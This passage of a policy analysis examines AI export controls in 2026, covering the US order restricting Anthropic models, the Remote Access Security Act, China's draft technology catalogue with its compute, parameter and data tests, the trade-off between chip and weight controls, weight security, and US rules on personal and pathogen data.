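However, the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. If object code isn't a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why a chat should be one just because distillation is possible. The comparison is limited, because the exclusion applies only inside the United States and sending object code abroad can still be an export. But distillation takes a great many requests, and the June order applied even to a foreigner who sent one. The case against the government seems stronger on this point, at least for ordinary users.

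The Treasury might have had a better claim to control a service, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But it imposes those sanctions under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars restrictions on "informational materials". A company could argue that the text a model writes falls into that category.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

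Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over remote use. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* for this purpose by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The House version would add "remote access" to the acts that the 2018 Act covers, alongside export, reexport and in-country transfer. The term would cover a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A Canadian in Seattle who queried a model in Virginia could fall within that definition.

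Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein read the bill as a sign that the House thought BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency already has. The bill's supporters were also mainly concerned with chip rental. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, presents the bill as a way to stop adversaries from renting advanced chips that they cannot legally buy.

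The Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is much narrower. It would cover only items on the Commerce Control List that are used from outside the United States through a "cloud infrastructure service". The users would also have to be people or organizations tied to China or another listed adversary. "Cloud infrastructure service" normally means rented computing power, so the bill probably would not cover someone who only uses a finished model through an API. The weights of frontier models are also no longer on the list. Both bills were still pending in late June, and the House bill was with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

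The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated rented chips without waiting for Congress. Morrison Foerster classifies the November 2026 rule on data centers as an end-use control, so the license requirement attaches to the hardware and BIS did not need to call remote use an export. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the measure as covering chips and servers and does not mention access to models. BIS may have chosen this approach because it was legally safer, but it would not work for a model running in Virginia on chips that never leave the country.

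### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reports that the company sued the US government in Washington, DC, on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claims, among other things, that the order went beyond the 2018 Act.

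Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms the dismissal. The court therefore did not rule on whether API access is an export, and the government has not given up the power it claimed. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the administration's voluntary review process for new models.

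Mayer Brown suggests a more regular way to use that power. Once officials know which technical features concern them, BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category for items with no permanent entry on the control list. Developers could then see in advance which models the control covered. A published entry would still not settle the dispute about access, because it would define the item and not the act of exporting it.

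### A rule for foreigners that reached everyone

Lutnick's order shows that a government can control a model without mentioning chips, data or training compute. It named two products, so nobody had to count operations or inspect a training set to know what it covered. But with this approach, officials need a new letter for each new model. A general rule would have to describe the models it covers, by the compute used to train them or by what they can do.

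The order is much weaker evidence that a control on weights can work on its own, because it mostly controlled a service. From June 26 to June 30, foreign employees of approved organizations could use Mythos 5 without a license but needed one for Fable 5, although the two share an underlying model. The two differed in their safeguards and customers. Anthropic's main technical change before the order was lifted was a filter on requests, which is separate from the model's weights.

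A control on the weights alone would have left ordinary API customers untouched, as Rozenshtein points out, but restricted Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers whom the company needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, cite a foreign-born share of up to 70 percent among technical staff at leading laboratories and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals excludes most of their engineers. That conclusion is too strong, since many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, but losing even a much smaller share could disrupt a laboratory's work.

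Controls on a service also require the provider to know which users are allowed access. A chip exporter knows where its shipments are going, but an API request does not reveal the user's citizenship. The June 26 exemption avoided this problem by naming approved organizations and including their foreign employees, so Anthropic had to recognize about a hundred customers but did not have to check anyone's citizenship. This can work for a specialized model with few customers, but when an order covers a public product with hundreds of millions of users and takes effect the same evening, the company has little choice but to shut the product down for everyone.

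## How does China's 2026 draft treat models, data and computing clusters?

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. It proposes 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), from the website of the state news agency Xinhua, reproduces the main text.

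Reuters had reported on July 7 that Beijing was considering export controls on models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. The brief describes the idea as mirroring the US order on Anthropic of June 12. Officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, republished by the financial news site 华尔街见闻. They could have started before or after the US order, so the draft may not have been a response to it.

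### The draft catalogue and the registration duty

The proposed additions to the catalogue are not binding until the ministries issue a final version. The public could comment on their scope, thresholds and exemptions until November 15. But the announcement also created a temporary registration requirement that took effect the day it was published. Anyone exporting a technology listed in its annex must first register the transaction on a Commerce Ministry website, even if the export was already under way on October 16. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

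An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad. Registration is also required when a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or actual controller, and the Commerce Ministry can require it in other cases by notice. The form mainly covers the technology's sender, recipient, destination and intended use, and the value of the deal.

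Registration gives the government information but, as the announcement is worded, is not a request for permission. The same requirement applies to technologies that the ministries propose to ban and to those they propose to license. The proposed bans are therefore not yet in force, although other Chinese laws may already block some of the same transfers.

*AI 企业出海（三）* (2026), by 刘, 蒋 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, explains that Chinese export law has two parallel systems that do not fully overlap. One, under the Foreign Trade Law, licenses exports of technology listed in the catalogue. The other, under the Export Control Law, covers dual-use goods, technologies and services. Announcement No. 48 uses the first, which helps explain why most of its AI entries concern know-how. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the same day that the controls would not cover products made with the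 listed technologies, according to the full transcript on the news site ifeng (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). These entries would therefore not cover a finished Chinese AI chip, even where they covered the technology for designing it.

### Three tests for advanced models

The draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or performs among the top ten models in the world. In practice this includes weights. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) lists them among the items covered, and the ministry's treatment of models installed abroad would make little sense if weights were excluded.

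The tests cover different models. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs 9×10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute limit, but the model exceeds the parameter limit if that limit counts every parameter. A model that uses all of its 500 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens is far below the parameter limit, but the compute test covers it because its training needs 1.2×10^26 operations. A smaller model could fall below both limits and still rank ninth in the world.

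At least one Chinese model already exceeds the parameter limit. Kimi K3, which the Beijing developer Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (人民网, the People's Daily website, 2026) calls it the world's largest open model by parameter count.

The 10^26 figure matches the one in US entry 4E091, but unlike the US limit, it would not rise as open models improved. A model that crossed it would be restricted regardless of its ranking, unless the ministries revised the entry. The spokesperson promised to remove technologies that were no longer advanced.

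### Data as a reason for control

The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", regardless of the model's size or rank. Both terms come from the 2021 Data Security Law. Core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, essential public welfare or major public interests. Important data is a broader, less sensitive class, which regions and government departments catalogue for their own fields.

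The draft exempts traces of 0.1 percent or less. If the share is measured in tokens, this allows 40 billion tokens in a training corpus of 40 trillion. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 30 billion words, or 300,000 books of 100,000 words each, so a "trace" in a frontier model's corpus could be an entire specialized archive.

The allowance also favors large models. If officials classed a billion-token archive of geological surveys as important data, the archive would make up 0.0025 percent of a 40-trillion-token corpus and fall within the allowance. In a 100-billion-token corpus for a specialized mining model, it would make up 1 percent, and the model would need a license. The developer could get under the limit by adding 900 billion tokens of ordinary web text, though the model might retain just as much information from the surveys.

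The result can also depend on how the developer counts the data. Developers often run valuable data through a model several times. If a 10-billion-token archive goes through ten times in a run of 40 trillion tokens, it supplies 0.25 percent of what the model processes but only about 0.025 percent of the distinct text. The unit also matters for images, since a photograph may take up two megabytes of storage but only a few hundred tokens. The ministries would need to specify the unit and whether the share applies to training as a whole or to each stage. The stage matters because a last round of fine-tuning on a small set of sensitive records can affect a model's behavior much more than its share of the total suggests.

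An exporter can't prove any of this from the weights, because nobody can work out the proportions of the training data from them. It would need records from the time of training that list every dataset's source, legal class and token count, and how many times the model processed it. If the exporter also deposited digital fingerprints of the dataset files with an outside party before training, it would be harder to substitute a cleaner corpus later.

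An auditor could then check a random sample of passages, drawn in proportion to how often the model processed them. If none of 3,000 equally long passages were sensitive, the auditor could be about 95 percent confident that the true share was below 0.1 percent. Six sensitive passages out of 12,000 would support the same conclusion.

Sampling the data is easier for the auditor than recognizing which of it is core or important. That may require access to lists that the authorities do not publish and a rule for data that has been summarized, translated or stripped of names. A company that builds on another developer's open-weight model may have no records of the original training. The ministry nonetheless expects exporters to judge for themselves whether the current registration duty applies to them, and the announcement does not list the makeup of the training data among the information for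 the form.

### Agents, clusters and chip designs

The draft has separate entries for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It would restrict agent technology above a certain level of performance. According to the Yuyuan Tantian article, it would ban such technology if it is specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defense or core government work. Two agents with identical software could therefore have different legal status because one was built for a ministry.

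Some entries cover AI systems based on what they do, so developers could not avoid control by using little compute. The ministry would ban 14 technologies across all fields, including AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict 26, including AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. These two entries can overlap, because a general model can both find a flaw and write code to exploit it.

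For computing clusters, the draft covers the high-speed links between chips or groups of chips, which large training runs need to exchange results. It also covers the design of AI processors. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, lists 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chip designs among the prohibited technologies. A 2.5-dimensional design places several chips side by side on a shared base that connects them, while a 3-dimensional design stacks them.

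These entries would protect China's methods for designing and connecting chips. Unlike US chip controls, they would do little to limit how much computing power a foreign buyer has.

The ministry also proposed automatic licensing, or similar relief, for exports of AI technology when a Chinese company builds and runs its own computing center abroad or has a chip manufactured there. It is unclear how this would work for a 2.5-dimensional chip if the design is on the prohibited list. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply for licenses for restricted technologies but cannot export prohibited ones. If that is right, a chip designer might be unable to send its most advanced designs to a foreign factory.

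### Using a model from abroad and installing it there

The ministry's general test is whether a restricted technology leaves China. It therefore excludes API calls, apps, web pages and software services that use restricted models, so a customer in Jakarta could query a model in Beijing without a license. The controls do apply if the developer installs the same model on the customer's own servers in Jakarta. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) makes the same distinction.

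| How foreigners get a restricted model | Do weights leave China? | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or web page served from China | No | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | Yes, in reduced form | Outside the controls |
| Installation in the developer's own cloud abroad | Yes | Automatic licensing or similar relief |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Yes | License |

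The lightweight version fits the general test poorly because a file does reach the foreign user's device. The ministry may regard a compressed model as a product, or as too weak to matter. A version small enough for a phone would normally have well below 2 trillion parameters. But data controls apply to models of any size, and a small model could in principle still contain what it learned from important data. The ministry worded these exclusions for restricted models and did not explain whether foreigners may use a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data, through an API.

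Under the draft, most foreign businesses can keep using Chinese models over the internet. Like the 2025 US rule, it is more restrictive for those that need to run a model on their own machines. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) raises the broader concern that the proposals could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies.

Unlike that rule, the draft does not sort countries into tiers, and the spokesperson said it targeted no particular country. It is not entirely neutral, however, because the ministry promised extra help for certain technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy.

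### Does a first open-weight release need permission?

The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Kimi K3's published weights would appear to be exempt from the new controls despite the model's parameter count. The controls would still apply to an unpublished successor and to any improvements Moonshot kept to itself.

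The draft would probably require a license for the first release of restricted weights, but not for later copying of the same weights. The announcement excludes only technology that is already public, and a model is not public until its developer posts it. The exclusion could also be read as freeing all open-source releases, since publishing a model puts it in the public domain. But the ministry's answers list open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would qualify for automatic licensing or similar relief, which would be unnecessary if open-sourcing needed no permission.

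The license may be easy to get. The ministry describes the process as close to "file and export at once", which suggests that it is more a notification than a review of each model. The government would still learn of a release beforehand, and it could later make approval harder without changing the list of covered models. Before the draft appeared, leaders of Chinese laboratories had reported no official pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society. But Asia Society doubted that the consensus for open weights was as durable as these leaders believed.

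Yuyuan Tantian wrote on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered and completed open-source releases and licensing deals abroad. These first reported cases show that registration need not take long, at least for prominent companies. They do not settle whether an open release alone triggers the duty to register, because licensing technology for use abroad requires registration anyway. A cautious developer would register even for an open release alone, since an open license also permits foreigners to use the model.

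Automatic licensing probably would not help a developer whose model was trained on core data, if Liu is right that prohibited technologies cannot be exported at all. If someone leaked such a model, the announcement is unclear on whether the weights would then count as public. Liu and another lawyer involved in the discussions said companies were waiting for more specific operating guidance.

### Separate entries with shared tests

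The Chinese entries on models depend less on chip controls than 4E091 did, because they cover technology leaving China, whatever hardware the developer used. They would still work if the ministries dropped the entries on chip design and cluster links from the final catalogue. The weakness of this approach is that a Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia and keep the weights there. The code and methods it sent from China might need a license, but it is less clear that the weights would ever be exported from China.

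The draft lists models separately, but an exporter still needs records of compute and data to prove that a model is not on the list. A model with more than 2 trillion parameters is restricted whatever chips or data it was trained on, and anyone holding the weights can count the parameters. To export a smaller model freely, its developer must show that it is outside the world's top ten, that training took no more than 10^26 operations, and that the corpus held no more than a trace of core or important data.

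## Do controls on weights work without controls on chips, and the reverse?

China's draft would restrict models without rationing chips, and since November 2026 the United States has restricted chips without a control-list entry for weights. How well either approach works depends on what a rival can use instead. A rival that can't get the weights can train its own model if it has enough chips, while one with few chips can skip training if it obtains someone else's weights.

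### A rival with chips but no weights

Suppose a government bans exports of frontier weights but lets anyone buy chips. A foreign laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The project would take longer, because engineers also have to gather data, test designs at small scale and restart failed runs.

Even that delay overstates the ban's effect, because a company that sells access to a closed model has little reason to give its weights to a competitor. US developers of closed models already withheld their weights from Chinese laboratories when BIS was not enforcing entry 4E091, and Moonshot trained Kimi K3 anyway. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew attention for approaching the performance of leading US systems with comparatively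 limited computing resources.

A weight control does more against groups that could never train such a model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an index in which renting one Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in November. If a B300 sustains 900 trillion operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 31 million chip-hours and cost roughly $220 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Few criminal groups could pay for that or hide the cluster. They need the finished weights, so keeping the weights from them helps even if chips are freely on sale, provided no comparable model is available elsewhere.

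BIS argued in 2025 that a rival without chips can't replace the weights. This holds for a small group under almost any chip policy, but for China it holds only as long as the chip controls work.

### A rival with weights but few chips

Suppose chips are restricted but the rival already has the weights because someone published, sold or stole them. At one byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so holding one copy in memory requires 25 H100s. An operator would probably use 32 (four standard servers) because each conversation also takes up memory. Newer chips hold more, and developers can often compress each weight to half a byte with little loss of quality.

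| Chip | Memory | Chips per copy, one byte per weight | Chips per copy, half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 25 | 13 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 15 | 8 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 7 | 4 |

A single server with eight B300s can therefore run the model for about $1,400 a day at the November price. Export controls can hardly keep every such server out of a large country. They can restrict training more easily, because 32 H100s would need almost 250 years to perform 10^26 operations.

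The rival could even run the model without restricted chips. If the model uses 50 billion of its weights for each token, the computer must read 50 gigabytes per token. Ordinary server memory can supply roughly 500 gigabytes a second, which allows about ten tokens a second. That is slow, but still useful to one person.

Serving many people takes far more hardware. Producing a token requires about two operations for each weight used, or 10^11 in this example. If the 32 H100s run at a tenth of their peak speed, they produce about 32,000 tokens a second, enough for 640 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A million such conversations would take about 50,000 chips, as many as the 2025 rule would have allocated to a typical non-partner country over three years. These figures are rough, but they show why chip controls limit how widely a rival can use a model much more than they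 limit whether it can have one.

Moonshot had the weights of its own model but not enough computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted to use it. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers after a rush of users strained its capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says Moonshot sought chips in Europe mainly to run models, though it also asked about training clusters.

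Whether a limit on scale is enough depends on which threat the government is worried about. Chip controls are a weak defense against an intelligence service looking for flaws in a power company's software, which might get all it needs from a few hundred copies of an AI agent running at once. They are a much better defense against a country that wants to automate much of its office work or weapons research, because that takes tens of thousands of chips or more.

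Chips also affect how long stolen or published weights stay useful. A laboratory with a large cluster can keep training the model and build a successor, while one with 32 chips can do little more than fine-tune it. As better models appear, the smaller laboratory will need newer weights from someone else to keep up.

### Theft and the security of weights

Export controls on weights help against theft mainly if they come with security standards. Thieves would ignore a license requirement, and US prosecutors usually cannot reach foreign intelligence officers. The requirement might add a charge against an employee who sends a drive abroad, but laws on trade secrets and computer crime already cover much of that conduct.

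BIS attached security standards to 4E091 in 2025, including vetted staff, dedicated storage devices and limits on outgoing data. But they were conditions of a license exception, so they did not bind a developer that kept its weights in the United States and exported nothing, even though those weights would be just as attractive to a thief. A government could instead set standards for domestic servers under another law, or as a condition of public contracts, without deciding what counts as an export.

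Vetting and dedicated devices mainly guard against insiders, and limits on outgoing data guard against theft over a network. For a 2,000-gigabyte model, the 2025 limit on outgoing data would have applied to any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes a second. A research cluster with few outside connections could stay below that speed, but a popular service could not. A million tokens a second, at four bytes each, is four megabytes a second of legitimate answers. At that rate, a thief who disguised the weights as answers could copy them all in under six days. The developer would therefore have to inspect what leaves its servers as well as limit the volume.

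Even good security can fail, and chip controls then reduce the damage by limiting how widely the thief can use the model. But they also make theft more attractive, because a rival that can't buy a training cluster gains more from stolen weights than one that can. A government that tightens chip controls therefore has more reason to protect weights as well.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

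Before November 2026, a Chinese company that needed a license to get advanced AI chips could still rent them from someone else's data center in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position on rented computing without abandoning it.

Since November 19, a supplier has needed a license if it knows that advanced AI chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

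"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s, or roughly 1.5 percent of the 2025 rule's allocation for a country. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

At 40 percent of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP delivers about 9.5×10^24 operations a year, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A Chinese company could still train the 2.5-trillion-parameter model from the previous section, which needs 9×10^24 operations, in just under a year without exceeding the limit.

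The limit leaves more room for running models than for training them. On the estimates above, 760 H100s could handle about 15,000 simultaneous conversations with a 2-trillion-weight model. A company might also rent that much capacity at each of several unconnected sites, because separate copies of a chatbot do not need to communicate. A training run spread across those sites would require connecting them so that its chips could communicate, which would probably make the sites "linked".

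Other provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after it receives its chips, its owner or operator needs a license at that point.
- Suppliers cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of US content.
- A data center that was already above the limit has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

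That last provision gives BIS leverage over foreign companies that already have chips but will want to buy newer ones. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS kept one change from the 2025 rule, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

Five countries now need a license for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-headquartered companies must file monthly reports to be exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system.

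BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it saw less danger in them. The status of the chips therefore depends on what software they run. A Chinese retailer could use the same cluster to recommend shoes during the day and train a language model at night. The data center would need contracts, audits or workload monitoring to tell the two apart, but cloud companies often can't see what their customers run.

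BIS also justifies the rule by referring to models. It says it wants to keep certain foreign companies from having enough computing power to train or run advanced AI models, which could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But the rule limits the quantity of hardware and doesn't identify any model, whereas 4E091 controlled models according to the amount of computation used to train them. A chip rule can work without a list of controlled weights, but officials still need some idea of which models worry them to decide how much computing power is too much.

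John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the rule closes loopholes China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chinese companies still have another legal route to advanced chips, because a January 2026 BIS policy allows case-by-case review of exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. The policy, published in the Federal Register, kept a presumption of denial for users outside China that are headquartered there, so a Chinese company might have a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur. An H200 has more memory than an H100, so approving H200 exports makes it easier to run large models.

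### How far chips hold back Chinese developers

Chinese developers have made considerable efforts to use Nvidia's chips. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated some of them in Malaysia for Alibaba. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot wanted more of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips for a model significantly larger than Kimi K3.

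Moonshot had arranged to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia for $150 million but dropped the deal the week the new rule was announced, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the November price of a B300, that sum would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, several times the new limit. The actual terms may have differed, but the cancellation is good evidence that the rule changed at least one company's plans almost immediately.

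The Business Times reported on November 26, a week after the rule took effect, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule permits rentals below the limit and lets data centers apply for licenses.

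If each new model is L months behind the frontier when it comes out, and T months pass between releases, the developer's average lag is L + T/2 and its longest is L + T. A delay that doubles T from six months to twelve would therefore add three months to the average lag and six months to the longest. The effect would be larger if a shortage of chips also made each new model weaker.

The same report says that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on better US safeguards against distillation, and said that the new chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. The missed target is therefore little evidence of how well the November rule works, since the rule had only just taken effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes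 pressure from both the US government and US developers.

Chip controls have not kept Chinese models far from the frontier, as Kimi K3 shows. But K3 is hard to use as proof that chips matter little, because Yu also reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware and improperly extracted capabilities from US models. If Moonshot did use restricted chips, the controls failed to block its access to them. If it didn't, K3 is better evidence that a developer can get close to the frontier without such chips.

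A smaller, disputed deal raises the same problem. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. With the usual eight chips per server, each copy of Kimi K3 needs two servers at one byte per weight, so 32 servers could hold 16 copies. That would be useful for serving customers or running experiments, but the cluster is small for training a frontier model.

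Chip controls appear to slow Chinese developers and limit how many customers they can serve. Nobody outside the companies can say by how much, because the controls have changed repeatedly, companies conceal where they get their chips, and distillation can make up for some of the missing computing power, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes.

### Does denial speed up substitutes?

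Critics of chip controls argue that they help China's own chip industry. A company that can't buy or rent Nvidia chips has to spend its money on Chinese ones, which gives Chinese manufacturers revenue and experience. Its engineers also adapt their software to those chips, so the company has less reason to return to Nvidia. The November rule could strengthen this effect by blocking rentals that let Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's software.

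Restrictions can also encourage companies to build more efficient models. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times reports the company's claim that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If the claim is true, a copy that needs ten H100s at one byte per weight can match a 3-trillion-parameter model that needs 38. Z.AI might have pursued this design without the restrictions, since any company would want a cheaper model.

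Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls did not create that ambition. Money and customers also don't help much if manufacturers can't get the machines to make advanced chips, and the United States restricts those machines too. The November rule adds checks on foundries and packaging companies to make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

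Moonshot's search for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and Europe suggests that Chinese substitutes were not yet good enough, or not available in sufficient numbers. This is fair evidence about 2026 but little evidence about 2031, because a company will prefer the better chip today even if losing access to it would eventually produce a strong Chinese competitor to Nvidia.

The disagreement is largely about time. Suppose China's computing power would double every year with imported chips, and that denying it those chips cuts its computing power to a quarter of that level but makes it grow 2.5 times a year. After about six years, China would have as much computing power as it would have had with imports, and from then on it would have more. If denial raised growth to three times a year, this would take about three and a half years. These numbers are invented, but each side's position depends on assumptions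 of this kind. Someone who thinks the next three years of AI development will be decisive can favor denial even while accepting that it speeds up the development of substitutes.

Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that denying chips matters less in the long run than its supporters think, and that governments should focus on the places where people use models, such as cloud services, APIs and monitoring systems. That focus makes sense for closed models but offers no protection against someone who runs a stolen copy on their own servers.

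## Can weights be controlled if training data and model outputs are not?

A rival may still get much of what it wants without a model's weights by training on the same data, asking the model for sensitive technical information, or using the model's answers to train its own model. US law treats these routes separately. The Justice Department restricts sales of certain personal data, the Commerce and State Departments control technical information whatever its source, and no US export rule specifically covers the use of a model's answers for training.

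### Personal data used for training

Most of the US Justice Department (DOJ) data security rule, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on April 8, 2025. It is meant to stop six "countries of concern", including China and Russia, from collecting sensitive data about Americans through commercial deals. *Data Security*, an overview on DOJ's website, calls the restrictions "effectively export controls" and mentions AI development among the uses that concern the department.

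The rule, DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), covers data related to the US government in any amount, and personal data above set limits: 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as face images, and 10,000 for health or financial records. It applies even if the data is encrypted or has names removed. A US company may not sell or license such data to a buyer that is based in a country of concern or at least half owned by parties there. It may give vendors, employees and investors from those countries access only under security requirements.

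DOJ avoided two problems with controls on models. It treats reading data over a network as equivalent to exporting it, which rules out a dispute like the one over whether API access to a model is an export. It also generally treats a Chinese citizen living in the United States as a US person, whereas the deemed export rule depends on citizenship or permanent residency.

The rule has little effect on the text used to train most language models, because it excludes lawfully public data and information that doesn't relate to individuals, including trade secrets. DOJ has said it may extend the rule to data scraping.

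The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) can apply to a model trained on covered data if the model can disclose that data. In one example, the US subsidiary of a company in a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. If the subsidiary knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the records when prompted, the rule prohibits the sale to the parent, even though the subscription license doesn't mention the records.

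A model that learned to predict heart disease from the same records, but couldn't reproduce any of them, would probably be outside the rule. China's draft would instead control some models because of their training data, even if they had memorized none of it.

The reasoning in the chatbot example, which involves a subscription, applies even more strongly to a sale of weights, because the buyer could run the model without filters and try any number of prompts. A free release might fall outside DOJ's rule, which covers only transactions that involve payment or something else of value. The rule was meant to protect Americans' records from foreign governments, not to limit how capable foreign models become.

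### Pathogen data

Controls on training data look more useful in biology. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens of biological sequences takes 6×10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. Sixty-four H100 chips could do this in about 27 days. Chip controls and compute thresholds can do little about a project that small, but its developer may struggle to get the right data.

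More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on pathogen data around the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes sorting this data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels". According to *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, only about 1 percent of biological data would face extra restrictions, namely the data that connects a pathogen's sequence to dangerous properties. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, also discusses controls on biological data.

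The same source describes how the teams behind Evo and ESM, two families of biological models, trained them without data such as the DNA sequences of viruses that infect humans. This made the models much worse at dangerous tasks but preserved their useful abilities. If this holds for later models, developers could release weights that need less control.

Leaving data out of a model's training offers protection only as long as that data is hard to find. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports a concern that other people can fine-tune a model on data that remains online. Data controls therefore work better for future experiments than for sequences already published. Pannu told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some developers voluntarily leave out viral data based on their best guess.

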